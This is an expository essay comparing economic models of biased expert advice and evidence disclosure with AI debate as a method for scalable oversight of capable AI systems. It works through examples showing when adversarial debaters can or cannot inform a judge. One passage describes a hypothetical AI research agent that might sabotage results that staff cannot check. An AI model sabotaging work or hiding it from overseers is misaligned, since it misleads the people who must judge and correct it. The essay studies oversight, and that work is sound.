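# Competing Biased Experts and AI Debate: What Economic Models of Advice Say about Adversarial Oversight

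## The two games compared

People who have to make a decision often know less than their advisers, who often have a stake in the outcome. For example, a legislature takes evidence from the agency whose budget it sets, and a patient asks a surgeon whether to have an operation. Since the early 1980s economists have studied these situations as small mathematical games, in which an informed *expert* speaks to a less informed *judge*, who then decides. (The economic papers usually call them the sender and the receiver.) In 2018 researchers in AI safety proposed a similar game called *AI debate*, in which two AI systems, the *debaters*, argue over the answer to a question before a human judge who may be far less capable than either of them. Each debater earns its reward by winning. Researchers in both fields study what a judge can learn from speakers who want to sway the verdict. How far the economists'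 theorems apply to AI debate depends on how closely the rules of the two games match.

### One expert and one judge

In the economic game, an expert observes a fact, called the *state*, that a judge wants to know. The expert sends the judge a message, and the judge forms a belief about the state and makes a decision. Both then receive payoffs that depend on the state and the decision. The expert can send any message in any state, and the judge cannot check it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) formally defines cheap talk as messages that do not directly affect the players' payoffs, so a message matters only through its effect on the judge's decision.

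*Hard evidence*, by contrast, is a message that the expert can send, or that survives checking, only in some states. Sobel gives the example of a pianist with a piano in the room. She can prove that she is at least as good as her playing shows, because nobody can play above their own ability, but she cannot prove that she is no better, since she might be holding back. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, divides most of the theory into models where an expert can withhold information but cannot lie, and cheap-talk models, where nothing stops the expert from lying.

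*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that cheap talk can be useful but does not generally lead people to efficient outcomes. In one example, a firm must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to mislead the firm, so it can believe what she says. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her claim, since she would say she had high ability either way. Whether a judge can learn from an expert's claim therefore depends on whether the expert's wishes vary with the truth in the way that the judge's do.

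Most real advisers fall somewhere between these two Sallys, and the standard model of this middle ground comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the usual textbook version, the state *s* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge picks a decision *a*, also between 0 and 1, and loses (*a* − *s*)², so the judge wants the decision to match the state. The expert loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)², so the expert wants a decision that is higher than the state by *b*, the expert's *bias*. Both players know *b*. If *b* is 0.1, an expert who sees that the state is 0.5 wants the judge to choose 0.6.

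Exact honesty cannot last here. If the judge took every report at face value, the expert would add 0.1 to each. If the judge expected this and subtracted 0.1, the expert would add 0.2, and so on without end. Farrell and Rabin point out that this regress shows only that the message cannot have a precise meaning. It may still have a rough one, because when the judge will believe only one of a few things, the smallest available exaggeration can be larger than the expert wants.

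To see this at work, suppose that the expert uses only two messages, "low" for states below some cutoff *c* and "high" for states above it. A judge who hears "low" knows only that the state lies between 0 and *c*, and the decision with the smallest expected squared loss is the middle of that range, *c*/2. After "high" it is (1 + *c*)/2. For the expert to keep to this rule willingly, an expert who sees exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages; otherwise an expert on one side of the cutoff, but close to it, would do better to switch. Indifference means that the expert's favourite decision, *c* + 0.1, lies halfway between the judge's two responses:

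*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = (2*c* + 1)/4

The solution is *c* = 0.3, the same cutoff that Wolitzky (2024) gives for this bias in *Lecture 4* of his game theory course at MIT. The judge chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An expert who sees a state of 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from either decision, so the loss is 0.0625 either way. An expert who sees 0.2 would like 0.3, so they prefer 0.15 and say "low". An expert who sees 0.5 would like 0.6, so they prefer 0.65 and say "high". The expert therefore never gains by saying "high" when the state is below 0.3 or "low" when it is above 0.3.

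With this bias, the expert cannot tell the judge more by using three messages. Wolitzky applies the same indifference condition to any number of messages and shows that each range of states must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths *L*, *L* + 0.4 and *L* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *L* is zero. By the same arithmetic, three distinguishable messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. The model's best-known lesson is that the closer the expert's wishes are to the judge's, the more the expert can credibly say. Crawford and Sobel proved this for a broader class of preferences than the quadratic ones used here. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria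 exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still stands.

An *equilibrium*, in John Nash's sense, is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. In games where one player has private information, economists usually add that the judge's beliefs after each message must follow from the expert's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. An equilibrium that meets this condition is called a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. The pair of strategies above is one. The expert's rule and the judge's responses are each best given the other. The words the expert uses are arbitrary, and Farrell and Rabin note that "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" would serve as well, provided that the judge understood them.

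The example also has an equilibrium in which the expert speaks at random and the judge ignores every message and chooses 0.5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one, even when expert and judge want exactly the same thing. Both players do better in the two-message equilibrium, where the judge's expected loss is about 0.031, compared with about 0.083 under babbling. The expert's expected loss is 0.01 (the square of the bias) higher than the judge's in each case. Crawford and Sobel suggested on such grounds that players would settle on the most informative equilibrium available. Farrell and Rabin go further and call babbling absurd where the players share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, although the definition of equilibrium does not rule it out.

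The two-message equilibrium still leaves the judge with considerable error, some of it caused by the expert. When the state is between 0.3 and 0.4, the expert says "high" and the judge chooses 0.65, although a judge who knew the state would prefer 0.15 to 0.65.

A second expert might help because a judge who hears only one has nothing to compare the message with. If two experts both know the state, their honest reports will match. When the reports differ, the judge can infer that at least one expert lied, though not which, and may be able to respond with a decision that both dislike. An expert who expects the other to be honest then has a reason to be honest too. Sobel's exact requirement is that, in every state, each expert must weakly prefer the decision that follows two matching honest reports to the one that would follow if that expert alone changed the report. A looser hope is that experts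 with opposing biases will expose each other's exaggerations. Wolitzky observes that if competition between experts brings out more information, the limits found with a single expert may matter less than they seem to. Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002), as *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) recounts, extended the single-expert model to several experts with identical information, and their answers depend largely on what the experts want.

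### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a practical difficulty in training AI systems. Developers can teach a system by having people judge its behaviour, but only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but then the criticism might be mistaken too, and somebody would have to point that out. Their proposal is to let the exchange of criticisms run until a human can see who is right. The simplest version has five rules:

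1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

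One of the proposal's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge swings back. Bob then says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge first feels sure, because this judge felt sure twice and was wrong at least once. A debater who abandons an answer halfway also loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob would deserve to win, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. The debaters follow one line of attack and reply instead of listing every consideration, and the judge relies on each debater to have chosen its strongest line.

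The game of Go is the clearest example of why debate might work. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, is good, but can watch two copies of the program finish the game from that move and then count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* generalizes this by treating a two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but concedes that few problems come in that form by default.

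The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether it holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, and offer as early support an analogy with complexity theory and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, that ordinary training methods would find something close to such an equilibrium, and that debaters trained this way would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. The claim concerns debaters who play well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) states it as a hypothesis about the limit of optimal debate, and notes that even strong human debaters fall short of that limit, for example by misreading the text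 they are arguing about.

The rules mostly leave open what the judge can verify. When a question comes with more material than a person could read, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it as they argue, but require those parts to be genuine. Debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. In the economists' terms, the debaters' arguments are cheap talk and the material they reveal is hard evidence.

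### Training signal and supervision

Debate has two uses that discussions often conflate. The first is as a training signal. Two copies of a model debate each other many times, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and reinforcement learning makes the winning habits more common. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer the model gives at the second step of the game. The reasoning is that a model trained against a capable opponent will still open with an answer it can defend. A second model can also learn to predict human verdicts and replace the human judge in most training debates.

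The other use of debate is to help a person supervise work they could not assess alone. Here the content of the debate matters, because the judge can use the opponent's objections to decide what to check. Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as enabling a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model. To test whether having an opponent helps, experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back. Consultancy is the closest arrangement in AI research to the economists' single expert.

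The two uses overlap when a human verdict has to serve as a reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose AI agent does research tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. Staff cannot easily tell whether the agent has sabotaged a result, so debate is meant to help them reward it correctly. The company would keep training the agent this way after deployment. Two of the claims in the safety case concern the game itself. The first is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, and the second is that debaters at an equilibrium are honest in all but a small fraction of cases. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make the whole argument convincingly. Economists mostly study only the second kind of claim. They assume that the players are in equilibrium and ask what the judge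 learns, whereas developers also have to train the debaters to reach an equilibrium.

The table sets out the rules of the two games in their original forms, with the usual two-expert extension where it changes an entry.

| | Crawford and Sobel's game | The debate game of Irving and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' aims | The expert cares about the decision and wants it a fixed distance from the judge's ideal, so the favourite decision moves with the state. A second expert may have a different bias. | Each debater wants only to win. One debater's gain is the other's loss. |
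| Messages | Cheap talk: any message is possible in any state, at no cost. | Short statements in ordinary language, mostly cheap talk. Debaters may also reveal parts of the source material, which must be genuine. |
| Order of speaking | One message, then the decision. Two experts typically speak once each, at the same time. | Both debaters state answers, then take turns and reply to each other up to a limit. |
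| Speakers' knowledge | The expert knows the state exactly, and so does a second expert in the standard extension. | Both debaters see the question and any material that comes with it. The theory gives them unlimited computing power; real debaters may not know the answer. |
| Judge | Chooses from a continuous range of decisions, knows the expert's bias, updates by Bayes' rule and bears the loss from a poor decision. | A person, or a model that predicts a person's verdicts, who follows an instruction and names a winner. |
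| Solution concept | Bayesian Nash equilibrium, usually with several equilibria, of which babbling is always one. | Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game between the debaters, which developers hope to approximate by training a model against copies of itself. |

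## What the speakers want

A debater rewarded only for winning wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. Economists call these *state-independent preferences*. The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, wants a different decision in every state. The best-known results about consulting two experts also assume that each expert's preferred decision depends on the truth, and they do not hold for speakers who only want to win.

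### Opposed experts on one scale

Suppose a minister, the judge, must decide what share of a budget to spend on a project. The right share, called the state, lies between 0 and 1. Two experts know the state: a spender with a bias of 0.1 and a saver with a bias of −0.1. They report at the same time, and the judge hopes both will tell the truth. If the reports match, the judge can choose the share they name. If the spender says 0.6 and the saver says 0.5, it is harder to know what to choose.

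If only one of them lied, either the right share is 0.5 and the spender exaggerated it, or it is 0.6 and the saver understated it. A spender who knows that the share is 0.5 would most like 0.6, and prefers any decision between 0.5 and 0.7 to the 0.5 that honesty would bring. A saver who knows that the share is 0.6 would most like 0.5, and prefers any decision between 0.4 and 0.6 to the 0.6 that honesty would bring. The judge cannot tell which of them lied, so the decision has to deter both lies. It must therefore be 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more, which rules out the natural compromise of 0.55.

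Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, turn this reasoning into an exact test for *full revelation*, an equilibrium in which the judge learns the state exactly. It is possible if and only if every pair of conflicting reports leaves the judge at least one decision that tempts neither expert to lie. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range of decisions that tempts an expert is twice as wide as the expert's bias, so the ranges of two opposed experts can cover the whole scale only when the sizes of their biases add up to more than 0.5. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, had already proved that 0.5 is the exact dividing line for opposed experts on one scale. The spender and the saver have biases of 0.1 each, which add up to 0.2, so full revelation is possible. A lone expert with the same bias can tell the judge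 only whether the state is above or below 0.3.

The drawback is that the judge must respond harshly to disagreement. Battaglini gives an example of such an equilibrium. Applied to these numbers, it has the judge spend nothing whenever the spender's figure is higher than the saver's, or spend everything if the spender's figure is also below 0.2. If the spender says 0.6 and the saver says 0.5, the judge chooses 0, even though both of them know the right share. In equilibrium the judge must want to carry out this threat when the time comes, and so must believe that the right share really is 0. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because honest experts never disagree, and Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event that had no chance of happening.

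Battaglini finds such equilibria implausible and proposes a test in which each expert has a small chance of unknowingly observing a random state instead of the true one. Disagreements then occur occasionally, so Bayes' rule applies to them. A judge who hears 0.6 and 0.5 will conclude that one expert probably made a mistake. If mistaken observations follow the same distribution as the state, the best decision is close to the average, 0.55. But then a spender who sees 0.5 can report 0.7 and obtain about 0.6, their favourite decision. Battaglini proves that, on a single scale, truthful reporting by both experts never survives this chance of error, whatever their biases. When both biases are large enough, no other form of full revelation survives it either.

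If both experts lean the same way, the judge can use a gentler method. With two spenders, the judge can act on the lower report. Neither spender gains by exaggerating alone, because the judge would still act on the other's honest figure, and understating would move the decision further from what they want. Battaglini points out that this equilibrium also fails once experts can make mistakes, and that it is open to collusion. For example, if two spenders each add 0.1, they get exactly what they want.

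A second expert can be useful even without full revelation, which is a demanding standard. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) consider experts who speak one after the other. They find that consulting both is always worthwhile when their biases are opposed and never worthwhile when they point the same way. In the published version (2001), they add that a right of rebuttal can bring full revelation between opposed experts. They also write in the working paper that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value." This is relevant to AI debate because a debater who wants to win in every state is as extreme as an adviser can be.

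### Decisions with two parts

Battaglini's best-known result avoids harsh responses, but it requires a decision with more than one part. Suppose a policymaker sets spending on education and defence. The right amounts are (*s*₁, *s*₂), which for now can be any pair of numbers. The policymaker chooses (*a*₁, *a*₂) and loses (*a*₁ − *s*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *s*₂)². Two analysts know the right amounts. The left-wing analyst has a bias of (1, 0), so they want to spend one unit more than the right amount on education and the right amount on defence. The right-wing analyst has a bias of (0, 1).

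The policymaker asks each analyst only about the subject on which that analyst has no bias. The left-wing analyst reports the right amount for defence, the right-wing analyst reports the right amount for education, and the policymaker spends what they say. If the right-wing analyst is honest, education spending will be *s*₁ whatever the left-wing analyst does. The left-wing analyst's loss is then

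(*s*₁ − *s*₁ − 1)² + (*a*₂ − *s*₂)² = 1 + (*a*₂ − *s*₂)²

The 1 comes from education, which the left-wing analyst can't influence. The rest is smallest when *a*₂ = *s*₂, so the analyst does best by telling the truth about defence. The same holds for the right-wing analyst on education. The policymaker learns both numbers exactly and never has to punish anyone, because any pair of reports describes a possible state.

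Both analysts would gain from an agreement to misreport, but each would then do better to break it. If the right amounts are (3, 5), each analyst loses 1 by being honest. If they secretly agreed to bring about (3.5, 5.5), each would lose only 0.5. But once the right-wing analyst has said 3.5 for education, the left-wing analyst does better to go back to 5 for defence and lose only 0.25. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses like these, no agreement of this kind would hold. The construction also still works if there are occasional mistakes, and the analysts need not know each other's biases exactly as long as the policymaker knows both.

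The biases do not have to line up with education and defence. The policymaker only needs to restrict each analyst to moving the decision along a line through the state at right angles to that analyst's bias. Suppose the bias has length *b* and the analyst moves the decision a distance *t* along this line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the analyst's favourite decision is *b*² + *t*², so the analyst does best by choosing *t* = 0, the truth, however large *b* is. Battaglini (2002), the published article, accordingly says that full revelation is generically possible "even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large."

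The construction requires the two biases to point along different lines. If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), one analyst wants too much spent on education and the other too little. Both are then reliable about defence but not about education, so for education the policymaker is back on a single scale. The same happens with (1, 0) and (2, 0). In theory, even a slight tilt, such as biases of (1, 0) and (−1, 0.01), is enough for full revelation, and Battaglini stresses how abrupt the change is. A real policymaker could put little trust in this result, however. The two lines at right angles to these biases are almost parallel, so a small misreading by either analyst moves the point where the lines cross about a hundred times as far.

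Ambrus and Takahashi raise the more practical objection that budgets have limits. In their version of the example, the policymaker divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare, and cannot spend a negative amount on any of them. The two reports may now add up to more than the whole budget, which cannot happen if both analysts are honest, so the policymaker again needs a response that deters lying. Giving everything to healthcare works here, because neither analyst ever prefers that to the right budget. Some other sets of possible states offer no such outcome. If the possible states form a disc, for instance, and the biases do not point in exactly the same direction, full revelation fails whenever either bias is longer than the disc's radius. Ambrus and Takahashi also show that if the possible states form any two-dimensional region with a smooth edge and the analysts are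 biased in different directions, full revelation depends on erratic responses, however small the biases are. Two almost identical reports can then lead to a decision far from both.

These constructions work because the experts care about the truth in some respect. The spender who sees 0.5 strongly wants to avoid a decision of 0, and the left-wing analyst wants defence spending set at the right level. An analyst who wanted as much education spending as possible and had no view on defence would have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about defence.

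### Speakers who only want to win

In a debate between two fixed answers, the verdict has only one dimension, since either A or B wins. The debaters' preferences are directly opposed along that dimension, and Battaglini's two-part construction fails in that case. The method for a single scale also fails, because it relies on a decision that both experts dislike. A zero-sum game has no such decision, since whatever hurts one debater helps the other.

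With pure cheap talk, even a more cunning judge has no other method, and the proof is short. Suppose that debater A argues for one answer and debater B for the other, that exactly one answer is right, and that both debaters know which. Take any fixed rule, possibly involving chance, that the judge uses to turn a transcript into a verdict. In the small example in the table below, each row is a way for A to argue, each column is a way for B to argue, and each entry is the probability that A wins.

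| | B argues in style 1 | B argues in style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A argues in style 1** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **A argues in style 2** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A wants a high number and B wants a low one. If A always used style 1, B would reply with style 2 and A would win only 40% of the time. But A can toss a coin to choose between the styles. Against B's style 1, A then wins with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5, and against B's style 2 with probability ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5. B can hold A to 0.5 by using style 1 a third of the time and style 2 otherwise. Since A can guarantee at least 0.5 and B can prevent anything more, A wins with probability 0.5 in every equilibrium. This number is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value.

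The table is the same whether A or B is right, because the verdict depends only on what the debaters say, they can say anything in any state, and their statements affect their payoffs only through the verdict. A's chance of winning is therefore 0.5 in both cases. More rounds would not change this. In a longer debate, each row is a complete plan for what A will say after anything B might say, so the table becomes enormous, but it is still the same in every state.

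A judge who relies on such a debate can do worse than one who ignores it. Suppose that, before the debate, the judge thinks A is right with probability 70%. A judge who follows the rule in the table will be correct with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. A judge who ignores the debate and names A will be correct 70% of the time. No other rule can beat 70%. If the value is *v*, the judge is correct with probability 0.7*v* + 0.3(1 − *v*), which is at most 0.7 and reaches 0.7 only when *v* = 1, which means A is certain to win whether right or wrong.

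The debaters might still reveal something about who is right. Several ways of arguing may do equally well against the judge's rule, and A might happen to use one when right and another when wrong. Someone who read the transcripts without affecting the verdict could learn from the difference. But if the judge changed the rule to exploit that difference, the debaters would face a new table, which would again be the same in every state.

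In the original debate game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the argument gives a slightly weaker conclusion. Each debater has the same chance of winning in every state, so an opening answer that works well when true works equally well when false. Both debaters could tell the truth in equilibrium, but only because they are indifferent between telling the truth and lying. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is false under these assumptions. If it holds in practice, the reason must be something other than the reward for winning.

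### A proposition about competitive debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reach a similar result for debates between language models. In their model, a question has two possible answers and each debater defends one. A debater's payoff is the probability that the judge's verdict agrees with its position. The judge starts with shared information, the debaters' initial answers and reasoning, and then reads their messages. Chen and colleagues call the messages cheap talk and observe that the game has a babbling equilibrium. Their proposition is that if the judge picks the best possible rule and the debaters then settle on the equilibrium worst for the judge, the judge errs exactly as often as with the initial information alone.

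The judge can always ignore the debate, so the best rule does at least as well as ignoring it. To complete the proof, Chen and colleagues have to show that the judge can do no better. They write that the debaters' optimal strategies make the messages independent of the truth, but they do not derive this from the payoffs. The value argument supplies the missing step, because for any given initial information, the debaters play the same zero-sum game whichever answer is right, so their talk cannot improve the verdict. The proof needs only the chance of each verdict to be independent of the truth, even if the messages are not.

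The repaired proof gives a stronger result than the proposition. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, no equilibrium improves on the judge's initial information. They present their proposition as a statement about the worst case and say that it is compatible with successful experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, in which, they suggest, the debaters reached "an informative equilibrium." But if debate helped the judges in those experiments, at least one of the assumptions must have failed there. Chen and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues for the finding that language models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. That cannot happen between optimal players whose table of winning chances is the same in every state. Either the table depended on the truth or the models were not playing an equilibrium, and nothing guarantees that language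 models following a prompt will play one.

### Where the value argument fails

Apart from equilibrium play, the argument makes four assumptions: the debaters can say anything in any state, they lose nothing by lying, the judge knows nothing relevant that they don't, and they care only about who wins. If any one of these four fails, debate may inform the judge, although for two of them a small departure is not enough.

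**Evidence.** Suppose that A can produce a supporting document if and only if A is right, and that the judge, on seeing it, finds for A with probability 0.9 whatever B says. When A is right, the table has an extra row with 0.9 in both columns, and its value rises to 0.9. When A is wrong, the table is unchanged, with a value of 0.5. With the same 70% prior, the judge is now correct with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A judge who understood the situation would always be correct, by finding for A if the document appeared and for B if it did not. Irving and colleagues' proposal makes this kind of difference between states possible by requiring that any revealed material be genuine.

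**Lying costs.** In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) study two news sources that know a number and report it to a reader. The reader prefers one of two options if the number is positive and the other if it is negative. The sources are biased toward opposite options. Either can misreport the number, but the cost grows with the size of the falsehood. The main model assumes that each source would agree with the reader in extreme cases, but Sanesi and Vaccari note that the analysis extends to sources that each favor one option whatever the number is, as a debater does.

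The loss from lying limits how far a source will misstate the number. Suppose a source gains 1 from getting its way and loses 4*d*² by misstating the number by *d*. A lie of 0.5 loses it 4 × 0.25 = 1, so no larger lie is worth telling. If the source that favours the positive option reports 0.6, the reader can conclude that the number is at least 0.1. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because what one source loses by lying does not go to the other. In the equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari analyse, both sources tell the truth when the number is far from zero, and each sometimes lies when it is close to zero.

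Even so, an opponent does not always help. Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding a second source benefits the reader when the second source faces a large enough penalty for lying. They compare competition with the least informative equilibrium that a single source allows. A sufficiently sceptical reader can learn almost everything from one source, and may then be better off without a second. In AI debate, penalising a lie also usually requires somebody to discover it, and the judge may be unable to.

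**Private knowledge.** The judge may know something that the debaters do not. This seems a promising way out, since the judge can compare what they say with information that they could not tailor their arguments to. In the simplest case, though, it gains nothing. Suppose that the two answers are equally likely and that the judge has a private hunch that is right 80% of the time. The verdict can now depend on both the hunch and the transcript. The debaters cannot see the hunch, but they know the truth, so they know which hunch is more likely. They therefore play one table when A is right and another when B is right, with each entry averaged over the hunches that the judge might have. If the values of the two tables are *v*ₐ and *v*ᵦ, the judge is correct with probability

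½*v*ₐ + ½(1 − *v*ᵦ) = ½ + ½(*v*ₐ − *v*ᵦ)

so everything depends on how far apart the two values can be.

Each entry in the two tables gives A's chance of winning for one fixed pair of arguments. The transcript is the same whichever answer is right, so only the judge's hunch can make an entry differ between the tables. The difference is largest when the judge simply follows the hunch, which rules for A 80% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when A is wrong, a gap of 0.6. If A is right but B argues as it would if B were right, each entry is at most 0.6 higher than in the table where B is right. B's strategy holds A's chance of winning to at most *v*ᵦ in that table, so it holds A to at most *v*ᵦ + 0.6 here. Therefore *v*ₐ − *v*ᵦ is at most 0.6, and the judge is correct at most 80% of the time, which the hunch would have achieved without any debate.

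Private knowledge becomes useful when the debaters know more than which answer is right. Suppose A claims that a research result is wrong, B claims that it is sound, and each is equally likely to be right. If the result is wrong, the fault is equally likely to be in the data or in the code, and the debaters know which. The judge has a private impression of each part. An impression is bad with probability 90% if that part contains the fault and 10% if it does not, independently of the other. Without a debate, the judge's best policy is to reject the result if either impression is bad, which is correct 86% of the time. Now suppose A names one part, and the judge rejects the result only if the impression of that part is bad. If the result is wrong, A does best to name the part with the fault and wins 90% of the time. If the result is sound, A wins 10% of the time whichever part it names. The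 judge is therefore correct 90% of the time, because A's interest in winning leads it to name the faulty part when there is one. This depends on A not knowing the judge's impressions. If A could see them, it would name whichever part had made a bad impression, and accuracy would fall back to 86%.

**Other goals.** The last remedy is to give the debaters a stake in something besides winning. A small stake in the truth has no effect. Suppose a debater receives 1 for winning and a further *c* whenever the verdict is correct. When its own answer is wrong, it gets 1 if it wins and *c* if it loses. As long as *c* is less than 1, it prefers to win in every state. If its opponent has the same payoffs, both will argue as if they cared only about winning, and the judge will learn nothing. For the stake to matter, a debater has to care more about a correct verdict than about winning in at least some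 states. Sanesi and Vaccari's sources do in the main model, where each would rather lose than have the reader make a very serious mistake. With such sources, adding an opponent can help the reader even when lying carries no penalty, and in the standard equilibrium of the cheap-talk version it never leaves the reader worse off. Chen and colleagues propose dropping the reward for winning and having each debater aim to reduce uncertainty about the answer.

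## What the judge can check

Debaters who only want to win can tell a judge nothing through cheap talk, because they can send the same messages whatever the truth is. Checking can change this. Suppose the judge throws out every message that fails some check. With cheap talk, the same messages pass in every state, whereas with hard evidence, some messages pass only in certain states. An intermediate case is messages that a speaker can send in any state but that leave the speaker worse off when they are false than when they are true.

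### Scepticism towards a single expert

Hard evidence can make even one biased expert reveal everything. Suppose a supplier is selling a machine that an inspector has graded from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The buyer, who is the judge here, will pay a price equal to the grade they expect. The supplier wants the highest price whatever the grade. They can show the inspector's report or withhold it, but they can't forge it.

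If every supplier kept quiet, the buyer would expect a grade of 3 and pay 3. A supplier with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show the report. Once they do, silence can only mean a 1, 2 or 3, so the buyer pays 2 for a machine without a report. Now a supplier with a 3 does better to show the report, which lowers the price after silence to 1.5, and so a supplier with a 2 shows theirs too. Only a supplier with a 1 has no reason to show the report, and the buyer correctly reads silence as a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman published the argument in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom published it the same year.

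The same reasoning applies to vague evidence. If the supplier hides part of the report and proves only that the grade is at least 3, the buyer should assume that it is exactly 3, since a supplier with a 4 would have proved more. Sobel's pianist can prove only that she is at least as good as her playing. But she always wants to seem better, so she plays as well as she can, and a sceptical listener can therefore tell how good she is.

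State-independent preferences make cheap talk useless, but they help here. The supplier wants a high price in every state, so the buyer always knows in which direction the supplier would want to mislead.

Scepticism works less well when the expert might have nothing to show. Suppose that half of all machines were never inspected. Silence may now come from a supplier with no report, whose machine is worth 3 on average, or from one who is hiding a bad grade. If suppliers hide grades of 1 and 2, silence comes from the first group with probability 0.5 and from the second with probability 0.2, so the buyer pays

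(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57

A supplier with a 2 prefers this to the price they would get by showing the report, but a supplier with a 3 does not, so the low grades stay hidden.

An opponent can reveal the low grades that the supplier hides. If a rival wants the price to be low and has a copy of any report that exists, the rival will show every 1 and 2, while the supplier shows every 4 and 5. When neither shows a report, the buyer pays 3, which is right on average if there was no inspection and exactly right if the grade was 3. Sanesi and Vaccari prove a similar result for their two news sources. If the sources are opposed and their reports are fully verifiable, the reader makes the correct choice in every equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that competition also reduces how suspicious the judge has to be.

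### Competing speakers with little proof

In most disputes, the speakers can prove only some of what they say. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study several informed speakers in this position who address a judge one after another. They look for rules of inference that lead the judge to the whole truth even when the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that such rules require surprisingly little proof if the judge knows only that the speakers' interests conflict. *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, a working paper on the same subject, concerns speakers whose payoffs depend on the judge's decision and not on their private information, as in trials, lobbying and political debates. Debaters who only want to win also have payoffs of this kind.

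A judge can settle a dispute about a long list by checking a single item. Suppose A says a company's 1,000 sales add up to more than a million dollars, and B says they don't. The judge has time to compare only one sale with its receipt. The judge asks A to write down all 1,000 amounts, asks B to name one that is too high, and checks that one. A wins if the list adds up to more than a million dollars and the amount B names is correct.

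If A is right, A can write down the true amounts, and B will have no false amount to name. If A is wrong, any list that adds up to more than a million must overstate at least one sale, and B will name it. In both cases, the judge reaches the right answer after checking a single receipt. Without B, A could put the whole exaggeration into one sale, and a judge who checked one sale at random would find it one time in a thousand.

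For the check to work, B must want A to lose. If B, like A, wanted the judge to believe the higher figure, B would choose a correct amount and the judge would miss the lie. A must also commit to every amount before B chooses one. The judge doesn't need to know how likely A was to be right or how much either speaker stands to gain.

### Proofs that are hard to find and easy to check

In the economic examples, circumstances limit the evidence. A supplier whose machine got a 2 has no report with a 5 on it. Computation can impose the same kind of limit. Suppose A claims that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A may write down any pair, but only 83 and 97 will give 8,051 when the judge multiplies them. If A had made the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, no pair would have worked. The judge could not easily have found 83 and 97, but can check them in a minute.

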